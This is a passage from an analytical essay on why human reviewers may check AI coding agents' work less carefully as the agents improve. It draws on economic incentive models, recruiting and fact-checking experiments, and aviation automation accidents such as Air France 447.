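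An agent's change can span many files, and programmers can't always describe what it should do as one input and one result. Other designs therefore try to show how the parts of a program fit together. Schutz and colleagues cite Vibe-GUIDE, which displays a live graph of the project as the agent works. It helped developers understand the project better than a chat window alone did. Schutz and colleagues also propose agents that make routine edits alone but ask the developer to first predict or make any change that touches something central to the system. Asking for a prediction would give programmers back some of the active thinking that Endsley and Kiris's participants lost under full automation. It would also slow the work down, and many programmers use agents to work faster.

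## What it costs to pay people to check carefully

Careful checking slows the work down, and someone has to be willing to accept the delay. A reviewer who is alert, understands the code, and knows exactly how often the agent makes mistakes can still approve a change unread, because reading it takes time and usually turns up nothing. This differs from a lapse of attention or misplaced trust because the reviewer hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

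### When a check is worth the reviewer's time

Suppose a change is faulty with probability p, and a careful check finds the fault with probability d. If the fault escapes, the reviewer bears a loss L, such as an evening spent repairing the program or some damage to their reputation. The check costs the reviewer c. It prevents the loss only if there is a fault and the reviewer finds it, so on average it saves p·d·L. A reviewer who cares only about these things will check when

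p·d·L > c

With made-up values of d = 0.6, L = $500 and c = $20, checking is worthwhile when p is above 20/(0.6 × 500), or 6.7%. The table shows what happens as the agent improves:

| Faulty changes | Does the reviewer check? | Faults that escape, per 1,000 changes | Loss per fault at which checking starts to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | 40 | $333 |
| 5% | No | 50 | $667 |
| 2% | No | 20 | $1,667 |

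As the agent improves, the number of escaped faults first rises, peaking just below the threshold, and then falls. When the share of faulty changes drops from 7% to 6%, escaped faults rise from 28 to 60, and they don't fall below 28 again until the share is under 2.8%. The last column gives c/(p·d), the stake needed to make people check carefully again.

The sudden jump comes from treating checking as all or nothing. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) uses a simple case in which people choose an effort e between 0 and 1, at a cost to them of e²/2, and catch an error with probability e. Suppose a share p of changes is faulty and the reviewer loses L, in the same units, when a fault escapes. The reviewer's best effort is then p·L, up to a maximum of 1, and a share p(1 − e) of changes goes out faulty. With L = 5, that share is zero at p = 20%, 5% at p = 10%, and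 3.75% at p = 5%. As p falls, the share still rises and then falls, but gradually.

More faults can escape even when everyone has made a good decision. If a fault costs $500 in total, checking 1,000 changes when 5% are faulty would cost $20,000 and prevent 30 faults, saving $15,000. The reviewer is right to stop checking, much as Moray's operator was right to look less often at a reliable gauge. This becomes a problem when a fault costs other people more than it costs the reviewer. If each fault costs the company and its customers $5,000, the same checks would prevent $150,000 of damage and remain worthwhile until only 0.7% of changes were faulty, but a reviewer who bears a tenth of the loss would stop at 6.7%.

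Reviewers also decide whether to check based on what they believe p to be. A reviewer who thinks 2% of changes are faulty when 10% are won't check, so 100 faults per 1,000 changes will escape instead of 40.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The best-known test of this idea, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, comes from hiring. It models a recruiter who must decide whether a candidate is good. The recruiter uses a score from an AI to work out the probability P that the candidate is good, then either follows the AI or pays a cost C to find out the truth. A correct decision is worth 1, so investigating always yields 1 − C, while following the AI yields, on average, the larger of P and 1 − P. The recruiter therefore investigates only when P lies between C and 1 − C.

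A more precise AI pushes P towards 0 or 1, so the recruiter investigates less. With C = 0.1 and equal numbers of good and bad candidates, Dell'Acqua's formulas give these results for three levels of precision:

| AI alone is wrong | Recruiter investigates | Recruiter with AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of cases | 80% of cases | 1.0% of cases |
| 12.5% | 41% | 1.6% |
| 3.1% | 10% | 0.7% |

Halving the AI's errors makes the joint decisions of the recruiter and the AI worse, but improving the AI further makes them better again. The same pattern occurs in code review, although the recruiter, unlike the code reviewer, can see which cases are doubtful.

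To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing platform and had each judge 44 job applications. He paid them for an hour at their usual rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The job required mathematical ability, and he built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned each recruiter a "good" AI that was right about 85% of the time, a "bad" AI that was right about 75% of the time, perfect recommendations, or no AI. Recruiters knew roughly how accurate their AI was. They practised on twelve applications with feedback, and the main results come from the other 32. He left out 19 people who failed an attention check, but reports that including them gives consistent results.

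| | No AI | Bad AI | Good AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 |
| Clicks to reveal information | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |
| Accuracy score, from 1 to 10 | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 |

(The figures for the two AIs add Dell'Acqua's estimated effects to the average without AI.)

The difference in time between the good and the bad AI is large and very unlikely to be chance. The differences in clicks and in correct decisions (one percentage point, p = 0.52) could easily be chance. On the accuracy score, which combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, recruiters with the bad AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on what else the analysis adjusts for).

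In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters with the good AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI. Those with the bad AI spent ten seconds longer, perhaps because they knew it was weak and looked harder. That fits the inequality, since a higher p justifies more checking, but it differs from Dell'Acqua's conclusion that good AI made recruiters careless.

He also reports that the benefit of the bad AI came mainly from experienced recruiters. The benefit was 0.29 points on the accuracy score for them and 0.12 for less experienced recruiters, but this gap is well within the margin of error. That is too weak a basis for expecting senior and junior programmers to differ in the same way.

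### Whether the attentive person adds anything

The economist's worry applies only if careful checking improves the result. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) points out that the recruiters would have done better by not checking. The good AI alone was right 85% of the time, but recruiters who used it were right 74% of the time, because they overruled it when it was correct. Recruiters with the bad AI spent 50% longer on each application and ended up about as accurate as the bad AI alone. For simple prediction tasks like this one, Collins would remove the people instead of trying to keep them attentive.

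The results for recruiters who received perfect AI recommendations support him. They were told that the AI was right in more than 99% of cases, yet they still got only about 85% of decisions right.

Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, although he is more optimistic about the results for time and effort. The descriptions of the two AIs differed in wording as well as in the percentage. The good one was said to have performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the bad one was said to have performed "well" and made "some mistakes". If the wording caused the effect, a company could keep the better AI and describe it more modestly.

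Radiologists have shown a similar weakness. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study by the economist Alex Moehring and his collaborators. The AI in the study outperformed about three-quarters of the radiologists, yet those who could use it did no better on average than those who couldn't. The radiologists gave its predictions too little weight and didn't account for how often they and the AI were looking at the same information.

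In code review, overruling a correct machine usually does less harm. A recruiter who rejects a good candidate has made a wrong decision, while a reviewer who objects to sound code mostly starts a discussion, and can often settle it by running the program. But reviewers can also ask for changes that break working code. Suppose this happens to a share f of the sound changes they check. Checking then reduces the number of faults only if

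p·d > (1 − p)·f

With d = 0.6 and 10% of changes faulty, a reviewer can break up to 6.7% of the sound ones before checking does more harm than good. With 2% faulty, the limit is 1.2%. So a good enough agent would make Collins right about code too, even if reviewers don't get any worse. Whether agents are near that point depends on d and f, which we can't estimate from recruiters' decisions.

### Paying for accurate work

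Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who study business operations at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, argue that paying people to check AI output gets more expensive as the AI improves. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. As Yin and colleagues describe it, the employer can't observe effort and pays for accuracy, so a rational worker can submit the AI's output without checking it. To keep the worker checking, pay has to rise in inverse proportion to the AI's error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the required pay. In a discussion that Wharton summarises, Cachon said the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better".

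Suppose the reviewers in the code-review example have nothing else at stake, and the company pays them for each change that turns out to be sound, with no penalty for the rest. A check makes a sound result more likely by p·d, so the payment must be at least c/(p·d) to cover the cost of checking. At p = 10% that is $333, and since 96% of the checked changes will be sound, the company pays about $320 per change on average. At p = 2% the payment rises to $1,667 and the average to about $1,650, for a check that costs the reviewer $20. Nearly all of this money rewards reviewers for changes that were already sound before the review.

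Paying only for faults that reviewers find would avoid most of this expense. The reward would still have to be $1,667 at p = 2%, but the company would pay it on only 1.2% of changes, for an average of $20 per change, which is what the check costs. The paradox therefore depends on paying for accurate results regardless of whether the AI or the person was responsible. Code review often leaves a record of who found what, so a team could pay for finds instead. But reviewers would then have a reason to report trivial faults, and somebody would have to judge each claim.

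Each fault found costs more as p falls, however the team pays. Reviewers have to check about 17 changes to find one fault at p = 10%, and about 83 at p = 2%. At $20 a check, the cost per fault found rises from $333 to $1,667. Checking is still worth paying for if a missed fault would cost the team $5,000.

Yin and colleagues prove that accuracy-based pay must keep rising as errors fall, even under more elaborate rules, such as bonuses for a high overall score. When the error rate drops from 10% to 0.1%, simple pay per correct result has to rise about a hundredfold, while the minimum they prove for the more elaborate rules only triples, assuming workers don't mind risk. These rules might therefore cost much less than simple pay per correct result.

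Their remedy is to plant errors in a fixed share of tasks and pay workers a bonus for each one they correct. If 5% of changes contained a planted error, a bonus of $667 would make a $20 check worthwhile no matter how rarely the agent failed, and would cost the company $20 per change. The planted errors could be the AI's own past mistakes, so that they resemble real ones. The scheme works only if people can't tell which tasks are tests.

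Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, says a company might instead rationally put off adopting advanced AI, accept its occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. An earlier model by Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, similarly implied that an employer who wants effort from people may invest less in the AI's reliability. A software team would rarely need to go that far, because it can change which work gets checked.

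Bastani and Cachon also favour AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose an agent makes 20 faulty changes in 1,000. If the faults could be anywhere, the chance of a fault is 2% for every change, so the reviewer checks nothing and all 20 escape. If the reviewer knows that all 20 are among the 100 changes that touch billing, the chance of a fault there is 20%, and checking each of those changes is easily worth $20. The reviewer then finds 12 faults and misses 8, although the agent is no more accurate overall.

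### Which cases to leave to the machine

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed a method for deciding which cases need a person. They studied fact-checking, in which statements are classified as true or false. The AI gives each statement a probability x of being true, and these probabilities are calibrated, so 70% of the statements rated 0.7 are true. They then measured V(x), the share of statements rated x that people classify correctly when they see the AI's rating. Following the AI alone gives the correct answer with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If that probability is higher than V(x), the AI should decide, and otherwise the person should.

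If the AI's confidence is 95% and people who see this are right 88% of the time, involving them makes things worse. If its confidence is 60% and they are right 70% of the time, involving them helps. The designer doesn't need to explain why people make mistakes, because the effects of laziness, overconfidence and distrust of the AI all show up in V(x). But the method assumes that V(x) stays the same when the designer changes which cases people get and what they see.

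The researchers tested this in two stages. First, in an online experiment, they showed participants GPT-4o's ratings and estimated V. GPT-4o was a leading model in mid-2024. Then they used the estimates to predict how well people and AI would do under five arrangements, and tested all five. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result, which is good evidence that the assumption held in this setting.

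In the best arrangement, the AI decided the cases it was confident about and passed the rest to people, along with its rating. Leaving out the rating made almost no difference, so almost all the benefit came from dividing up the cases rather than from having people and AI work together on the same case.

The results only partly agree with Dell'Acqua's. People did put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this had only a small effect on the quality of their own information. Showing them the AI's exact rating was also at least as good as showing something vaguer, so making the AI's advice less precise to keep people alert would not have helped. The main problem was overconfidence in their own judgement, which led them to give the AI's rating too little weight. Reducing that overconfidence would have helped these participants more than giving them stronger reasons to check.

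Agarwal and colleagues also estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best arrangement would still send some cases to people, though far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide every case. This conclusion is close to Collins's position but rests on better evidence.

Using the method for code would require a reliable estimate of how likely each change is to be faulty. An agent's stated confidence isn't enough unless somebody has compared such statements with the faults found later. The fact-checking experiment also counted every wrong answer equally, while a missed fault in a payment system may do far more harm than an unnecessary objection. The researchers say the approach can handle other goals, and a team that gave missed faults more weight would send more changes to people. The experiment also can't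 show how often programmers would find the fault, since the participants were laypeople judging single statements.

### What programmers have at stake

Programmers probably have more reason to check than these models suggest. Someone who directs an agent often has to maintain the result, so they will have to track down any fault they miss. Their colleagues can also see what they approved, and many programmers would be embarrassed to let an obvious mistake through. These reasons all raise L. The recruiters, by contrast, had a small bonus at stake and would never have to work with the people they chose.

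Reading a change can also be worthwhile when there is nothing wrong with it, because the reviewer learns how the program now works. If that knowledge is worth b, the reviewer checks when

p·d·L + b > c

At p = 2%, the chance of finding a fault is worth only $6 to the reviewer in the example, so b must exceed $14 for the reviewer to read the change. A programmer who will build on the same code next week may well value the knowledge that much, and will then read the change however reliable the agent becomes. For someone reviewing another team's code, b may be close to zero.

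These incentives vary a lot within a single team. The programmer who asked for a change usually has to deal with any problems it causes, while the colleague who approves the pull request may never see the code again. A fault can take months to appear, and by then the reviewer may have moved to another project. The company could end up relying most on a second reviewer who has little at stake if the code fails.

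People also differ in how good they are at checking. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who choose between doing a task themselves and delegating it to an AI. Workers who can reliably verify the AI's output gain from having it, but others may delegate so much more as it improves that their work gets worse. A company that rewards everyone for speed would encourage this.

None of this evidence comes from experiments that varied programmers' pay or personal stake. Yu and colleagues found that people approved more of the agents' pull requests and commented less. The inequality predicts this if the code was improving, but growing trust would produce the same pattern. To separate the two explanations, researchers could randomly make some reviewers responsible for fixing any faults in the code they approve, then compare how many faults each group finds.

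### Accountability without time

Making reviewers answer for what they approve is an inexpensive way to raise L. Skitka and her colleagues found in the laboratory that holding people accountable for accuracy reduced automation bias. But if a company gives reviewers more responsibility and no more time, they may worry more without checking more carefully.

For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company a year after it began adopting AI. The company promoted the tools heavily, appointing "AI ambassadors" and having staff assess their own use of AI against a "maturity model". The researchers found little opposition to AI, but they did find heavier mental workloads and what they call accountability anxiety. They argue that verification becomes a burden when people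 have to rebuild enough understanding of AI-generated work to remain accountable for it. Pressure to adopt AI and unclear rules about its use made these problems worse.

Interviews at one company can't show how common this is, or whether anxious reviewers catch more faults. They do suggest that reviewers already feel responsible, in which case raising the stakes further may achieve little. Alami and other colleagues had earlier found that using AI to review code moved responsibility from the team to the individual. That should give the individual more reason to check, but it may leave them with nobody to share the work.

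Time limits how much any reward or penalty can improve checking. Suppose a reviewer has four hours a week for reviewing, and 30 changes arrive that each need 20 minutes, or ten hours in total. The reviewer can check 12 of them properly, and a harsher penalty for missed faults won't provide the other six hours. It might make the reviewer choose the 12 riskiest changes, which would help, or work in the evenings, or hold changes back until a manager objects.

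The cost c also depends on what the company counts as work. If it judges programmers by how many features they deliver, they appear to have done nothing during an hour of checking. Alami and colleagues recommend that companies recognise verification as legitimate effort and stop tying expectations about AI use to measurements of individuals. In the earlier example, if recognising review as work reduced its cost to the reviewer from $20 to $5, the original $500 stake would keep them checking until only 1.7% of changes were faulty.

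## What happened to pilots and other supervisors of machines, and how far the comparison holds

Most people who compare programmers with earlier supervisors of machines begin with aviation. Airline pilots have about as much reason to check carefully as anyone could, since monitoring is part of their paid work and they may die if they miss something important. If they still miss things, weak incentives are unlikely to be the main explanation, so aviation is a good place to look for other explanations.

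Sellen and Horvitz (2023), in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, give the strongest version of the comparison. Both work at Microsoft, and they like the word "co-pilot" because it implies that a human stays in command. They draw four lessons, largely from Bainbridge: people are bad at watching for rare events, lack awareness of the situation when they have to take over, lose mental as well as physical skills, and trust the machine too much.

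As an example of a bad takeover, Sellen and Horvitz describe a China Airlines 747 in 1985 whose pilot relied on the autopilot during an engine failure and became disoriented, and the aircraft plunged 30,000 feet. They then extrapolate each lesson from aviation to people who work with AI. They don't test the extrapolation, so its strength depends on what went wrong in cockpits and on whether programmers are in the same position.

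### What the automation took over

To follow a route by hand, a pilot has to scan the instruments, decide how to move the controls, keep track of the aircraft's position, and notice when an instrument fails. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, describe the systems that now do this work:

- The flight director works out which control movements the route requires.
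- The autopilot and autothrottle move the controls and set the engine power.
- The flight management computer tracks the aircraft's position and directs it from each point on the route to the next.
- An alerting system detects failures and recommends what to do about many of them.

Pilots still enter the route, talk to air traffic control, and take over when the automation can't continue. They are also supposed to check the computer as it works, for example by roughly calculating where the descent should begin or looking up a new course on a chart. Many airlines let them switch the automation off now and then for practice. The experiments below partly test whether pilots use these many opportunities to stay involved.

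### Which flying skills lasted

By 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues had already found that skills fade unevenly. They trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots had kept most of their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they were much worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the flight.

Casner and colleagues studied whether the same thing happens to pilots who fly all the time but leave much of the work to automation. In a NASA simulator, they tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours each. Only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off, yet the group could still fly that way reasonably well. Their main difficulty was controlling speed during the climb after an abandoned landing.

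Navigating without the computer went much worse. Almost all the pilots could still operate the older radio equipment, but only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Four failed to set the final course printed on their chart. Seven were off by at least two nautical miles in judging the point where they had to give up on landing, and six then failed to fly the published heading. The pilots had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next, which the computer normally does for them.

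The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings. This is how many of the 16 pilots did each thing:

| What failed | Said something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Left the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | Diagnosed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot's altimeter | 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| The pilot's heading indicator | 15 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
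| All airspeed indicators | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many did nothing useful about it. All five who didn't compare their altimeter with the other altimeters in the cockpit left their assigned altitude. Similarly, some of the programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues produced evidence of a fault and did not recognise it.

Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots, about every two minutes, whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (0.76). The researchers suggest that pilots keep their mental skills by following what the automation does, and lose them if they let their thoughts drift. This is plausible, but nobody had tested these 16 pilots years earlier, so the study can't show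 how much their skills had declined. Pilots whose minds wandered may also have made more mistakes that day without having lost any skill. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

The finding that pilots largely keep their hand-flying skills isn't settled either. *Flying the Needles* (2016), which tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots, reports in its title that automation erodes fine-motor flying skills. Casner and colleagues had also found some rustiness and recommended more practice.

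In programming, writing ordinary code fluently is probably the closest equivalent to handling the controls, and keeping track of what a program is doing and will do next is the closest to navigating. If skills fade in the same pattern, a programmer who has supervised agents for years might still write a loop easily but struggle to trace a wrong total back to its cause. This would make them worse at reviewing code, which depends far more on tracing than on writing code. The loss would also be easy to overlook, because they could still write code when asked.

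### Missed altitude callouts

In 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines flight became absorbed in a landing-gear light that had failed to come on because its bulb had burned out. While they worked on it, nobody noticed that the aircraft was slowly descending, and it crashed in the Florida Everglades. Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, recount that airlines responded by making one pilot responsible for flying and the other for monitoring. The monitoring pilot must call out certain altitudes as the aircraft climbs or descends, so that both pilots know what it is doing.

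Casner and Schooler counted how often pilots made these callouts. They studied the same 16 pilots in the same sessions, so the two studies are not independent. The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts (25%), although an experimenter was sitting behind them. Only one pilot made every callout.

The pilots' performance did not decline during a flight segment, even though segments lasted 16.5 minutes on average, long enough for much of the decline usually seen in laboratory studies to appear. But the pilots rarely monitored for more than a few minutes before other duties interrupted them. Those duties also interfered with monitoring. Pilots made 82% of callouts when they were only monitoring, but 42% when they were also talking or operating equipment.

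Pilots' wandering thoughts led to missed callouts mainly when there were few gaps between callouts. Approaches to the airport had frequent gaps, and pilots did most of their daydreaming then, so it caused few missed callouts. Arrivals, the earlier part of the descent, had few gaps. During arrivals, pilots who afterward reported thinking about something else had made 68% of their callouts, compared with 91% for those who reported thinking about the flight. A code reviewer can pause at any time, so the approach is probably the better model for code review.

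When the automation was doing as much as it could, pilots reported off-task thoughts 21% of the time when they were officially flying and 41% when they were officially monitoring. Both pilots were in effect watching the same machine, and they spent similar amounts of time on other tasks. Casner and Schooler suggest that the monitoring role itself may make people feel less involved. If that also happens in software teams, a colleague who approves an agent's change may read it less attentively than the programmer who requested it, even if both know the code equally well.

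A missed callout alone is unlikely to cause an accident, because the other pilot may be watching the altitude anyway and an alarm sounds if the aircraft strays too far. The 25% measures only how often one layer of checking fails.

### Air France 447

On the night of 31 May 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris. It crashed into the Atlantic less than four hours later, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, published its final report in July 2012.

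The captain went to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The one flying had 2,936 hours of experience, and the one monitoring had 6,547. About ten minutes later, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. Times in the table count from the disconnection.

| Minutes and seconds | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The copilot in the right seat takes the controls and pulls the nose up. A stall warning sounds briefly, twice. |
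| 0:11 | The monitoring copilot says "we've lost the speeds", then reads out system messages in a disorganised way. |
| About 0:20 to 0:31 | He notices that the aircraft is climbing and asks several times for a descent. The other copilot lowers the nose somewhat, but the climb continues. |
| 0:31 | The speed display on the monitoring copilot's side is correct again. |
| 0:45 | The monitoring copilot starts calling the captain. |
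| 0:46 | The stall warning returns and sounds for 54 seconds. The flying copilot applies full thrust and pulls the nose up. |
| 1:32 | The monitoring copilot takes over the controls. The other takes them back almost at once, without saying so. |
| 1:37 | The captain returns. The aircraft is at about 35,000 feet and falling at 10,000 feet a minute. |
| 4:23 | The recordings end. |

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to provide enough lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. According to the BEA, neither copilot mentioned the stall warning, and the crew never understood that they were stalling. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft had left the range of conditions in which it can fly normally.

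The crew was paying attention before the autopilot disconnected. They had discussed the turbulence ahead, warned the cabin staff about it, and just turned slightly to avoid it. The BEA found no good reason to fault their management of the flight up to that point. Monitoring broke down after the disconnection, when the copilot who should have been watching the flight path tried to diagnose the failure instead. It was dark, and he couldn't easily see how the other pilot was moving his control stick. When he noticed the climb, he asked for a descent without giving a specific target, saw the nose come down a little, and went back to the messages. A code reviewer can make a similar mistake by asking for a vague improvement, seeing that the agent has changed something, and moving on.

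The automation had failed obviously, as Bainbridge recommended, but none of the messages gave the reason, which was that the airspeed measurements disagreed. Later, the stall warning was also misleading. When the measured speed dropped below 60 knots, the computers rejected the data that the warning depended on, and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose, which was the correct action, made the data valid again and brought the warning back. At least twice, the copilot who was flying responded by pulling the nose up, which was the wrong action but silenced the warning.

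The BEA's findings point more to skills the pilots had never properly learned than to skills they had lost, although people often cite the crash as an example of pilots forgetting how to fly. Neither copilot had been trained to fly manually or handle unreliable airspeed at high altitude. They had practised stalls at low altitude, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming. The BEA also found that, like this crew, other crews who lost their speed readings in cruise never used the emergency manoeuvre for that situation.

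In the simulator study, Casner and colleagues made all the airspeed indicators fail. Of the 16 pilots, 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, but 14 of the 16 responded by lowering the nose. Half of them still set it off at least four times. These pilots were far more experienced than the copilot flying the Airbus and may well have known about the accident, but their difficulties suggest that sorting out contradictory instruments is hard for good pilots too.

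### A misunderstood mode and a driver who looked away

Asiana Airlines Flight 214 crashed while landing at San Francisco in 2013 after its speed fell too low. American investigators concluded that the pilot at the controls had unintentionally switched off the automatic control of airspeed because he misunderstood how the system worked. The automation on the Air France flight disconnected and sounded an alarm, but on the Asiana flight it kept operating according to its settings, which did not do what the pilot thought they would.

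That makes the Asiana crash a better comparison for a silent defect. An agent that misunderstands a request usually returns finished code that runs, rather than handing back control. Casner and Schooler point out that none of the four pilots in the cockpit noticed the falling speed, though it was shown on an instrument in plain view. Adding reviewers may help little if they all assume that the same thing is working.

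The best example of passive watching in the strict sense is a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A test car that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street. An operator sat in the driver's seat to step in if necessary. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, gives the timeline.

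The system had been driving for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of a set route. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. Uber had designed it not to brake in an emergency and to rely on the operator instead. The operator was looking down towards her phone until about one second before the impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

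The NTSB ruled out fatigue, drugs and alcohol, and concluded that the operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been paying attention. It called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The phone had distracted her throughout the trip, so this was probably not a vigilance decrement, in which she would have watched carefully for, say, 15 minutes before her attention faded.

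Moray's objection to blaming operators for the design of their work applies to Uber. The company had turned off the car's original collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them, and had moved to a single operator per car. The NTSB faulted it for managing safety risks badly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about their complacency. A software team would do something similar if it dropped its automatic tests because a person now approves every change.

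Few programmers do a job like this operator's, apart from those who watch an agent work on a live system, ready to stop it.

### What falling accident rates show

Airline flying became much safer over the decades when airlines automated their cockpits. Anyone who uses aviation as a warning has to account for this. Casner and Schooler doubt that people can ever monitor reliably, but they still end by writing that we should be grateful for today's safety record.

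The large fall in accident rates is good evidence against the strongest form of the warning, that supervising automation makes pilots so bad at their jobs that it cancels out the benefits. But many other things improved over the same period, including engines, weather forecasts, air traffic control, ground-proximity warnings, simulator training and the way crews work together, so we can't tell from the accident rate alone how much of the improvement came from automation.

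The accident rate also can't show whether pilots monitor well. In an invented example, there are 20 accidents for every ten million flights. Automation then prevents 12 of them, but pilots' trouble with it causes two new ones. Other improvements prevent three more, so the rate falls to seven. Automation has made flying much safer, but the two accidents it introduced can't be seen in the total, and accident reports don't include the 12 it prevented.

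To separate these effects, researchers could compare aircraft with more and less automation that flew similar routes in the same years, for airlines with similar training. Even a good comparison would measure only the combined effect of the machine and its supervisors. To estimate the harm from bad supervision, researchers would need to know how often the automation went wrong and how often pilots caught it, and pilots often don't report the cases they catch.

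Software could likewise improve even if reviewers get worse, but we can't assume from aviation's record that it will. Regulators certified cockpit automation before airlines could use it, and manufacturers and airlines changed designs and training after accidents. A team can start using a coding agent immediately, without certification and with whatever tests it already has.

### Where programmers have it easier

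Programmers' biggest advantage is time. The Air France crew had less than a minute before the aircraft left its normal range, and the operator in Tempe had a few seconds. A reviewer who is confused by a change can come back to it later. This removes most of the takeover problem, except when software fails in use. If a payment service fails at three in the morning and the engineer on call has to repair code that nobody on the team wrote, the engineer's situation is much more like a pilot's.

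Mistakes in code are also easier to reverse. A team can usually restore the previous version within minutes, whereas a stalled aircraft soon loses the height it needs to recover. Restoring the old code doesn't undo everything the faulty version did, though. The billing function that ignored refunds might have sent out thousands of wrong invoices before the team restored the code, and leaked passwords can't be made secret again. People may also check less carefully when they know they can undo a change. On balance, reversibility puts programmers in a much better position than pilots, at least for software that doesn't move money, private data or machinery.

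Programmers can also take their time inspecting the work. When the Air France captain returned to the cockpit, he had missed the first 97 seconds of the emergency and had no time to ask what had happened. A colleague who comes late to a pull request can read the whole change, check its history and run the program as often as needed. This helps only people who have the time and know what to look for.

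Cockpit automation seldom fails, while the professional programmers surveyed by Huang and colleagues modified their agents' code about half the time. Frequent corrections give programmers practice in finding mistakes and remind them that the agent makes them, much as people in Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulator monitored automation better when its reliability varied. But more failures mean more faults to catch, so a programmer could detect a larger share than a pilot would and still miss more. As agents improve, programmers will lose some of this practice and become more like pilots.

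### Where programmers have it harder

Both professions have independent checks, and programmers could have better ones. A team can run thousands of tests on every change with little effort, have a second person read it, and release it to a few users first. But the checks may not really be independent. The Airbus had three sources of airspeed data, but ice affected all of them at about the same time. If an agent misreads a request and then writes both the code and the tests, the tests will probably contain the same mistake. Programmers are therefore better off than pilots if the tests are written from the requirements, separately from the code, but worse off if the agent writes the tests to match its own code.

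Pilots face stricter training and licensing requirements than programmers. They have to qualify on each type of aircraft, pass regular checks and fly recently enough to keep their privileges. Casner and colleagues note that a pilot who hasn't flown for six months can no longer fly under instrument rules. Most programmers need no licence to approve a change, even to a payment system, and nobody tests whether they can still find a fault without AI. But aviation's advantage is smaller than it looks. The Air France copilots held every licence they needed and had recently done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed, but the exercise included none of the messages that confused them on the real flight.

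Pilots also get better feedback, at least as a profession. It took nearly two years to find the flight recorders of Air France 447, but investigators then reconstructed what the crew did second by second, and other airlines could learn from it. Code reviewers may never hear about the faults they miss, which puts programmers in a worse position. Giving them that feedback would be fairly easy, because the code history usually records who approved each change.

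Aviation's system also has gaps. Before the accident, crews had repeatedly failed to apply the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and according to the BEA, neither the airline, the manufacturer nor the authorities recognised the pattern. Those flights had ended safely, so having a procedure seemed to be enough. A software team can make the same mistake if it assumes that people review every change because a rule requires it.

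### Which lessons transfer

The lesson about practising mental skills seems to transfer well. The 747 pilots found it hard to keep track of the situation and make sense of conflicting evidence, and a code reviewer has to do both. Teams that worry about losing skills should therefore give people practice at diagnosing faults, which occasionally writing a routine function by hand may not provide. Sellen and Horvitz mention that airlines routinely inject faults into simulator sessions for this reason. The instrument-failure tests suggest varying those faults, since people who rehearse the same few failures may not cope any better with a new one.

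A second lesson is that automation should show what it is relying on. The Air France copilots knew that the autopilot had disconnected, but not what the computers had detected. The Asiana pilot didn't know which mode the plane's automation was in. A coding agent could state the assumptions behind a change, such as "classes that meet at ten count as overlapping", so that the programmer can object before reading any code. Simkute and colleagues report that users of early coding assistants had a similar complaint: they didn't know which parts of their code or comments a suggestion was based on. Listing too many assumptions would recreate the problem of the disorganised messages, so the agent would have to state only the few that matter.

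The callout study also gives teams a reason to protect reviewers from interruptions, though interruptions probably do less harm in code review than in the cockpit. A pilot who is talking when a callout is due has missed it, while an interrupted reviewer can go back to the unread code, but may not. A simple mark on code that nobody has read yet would partly reduce that risk.

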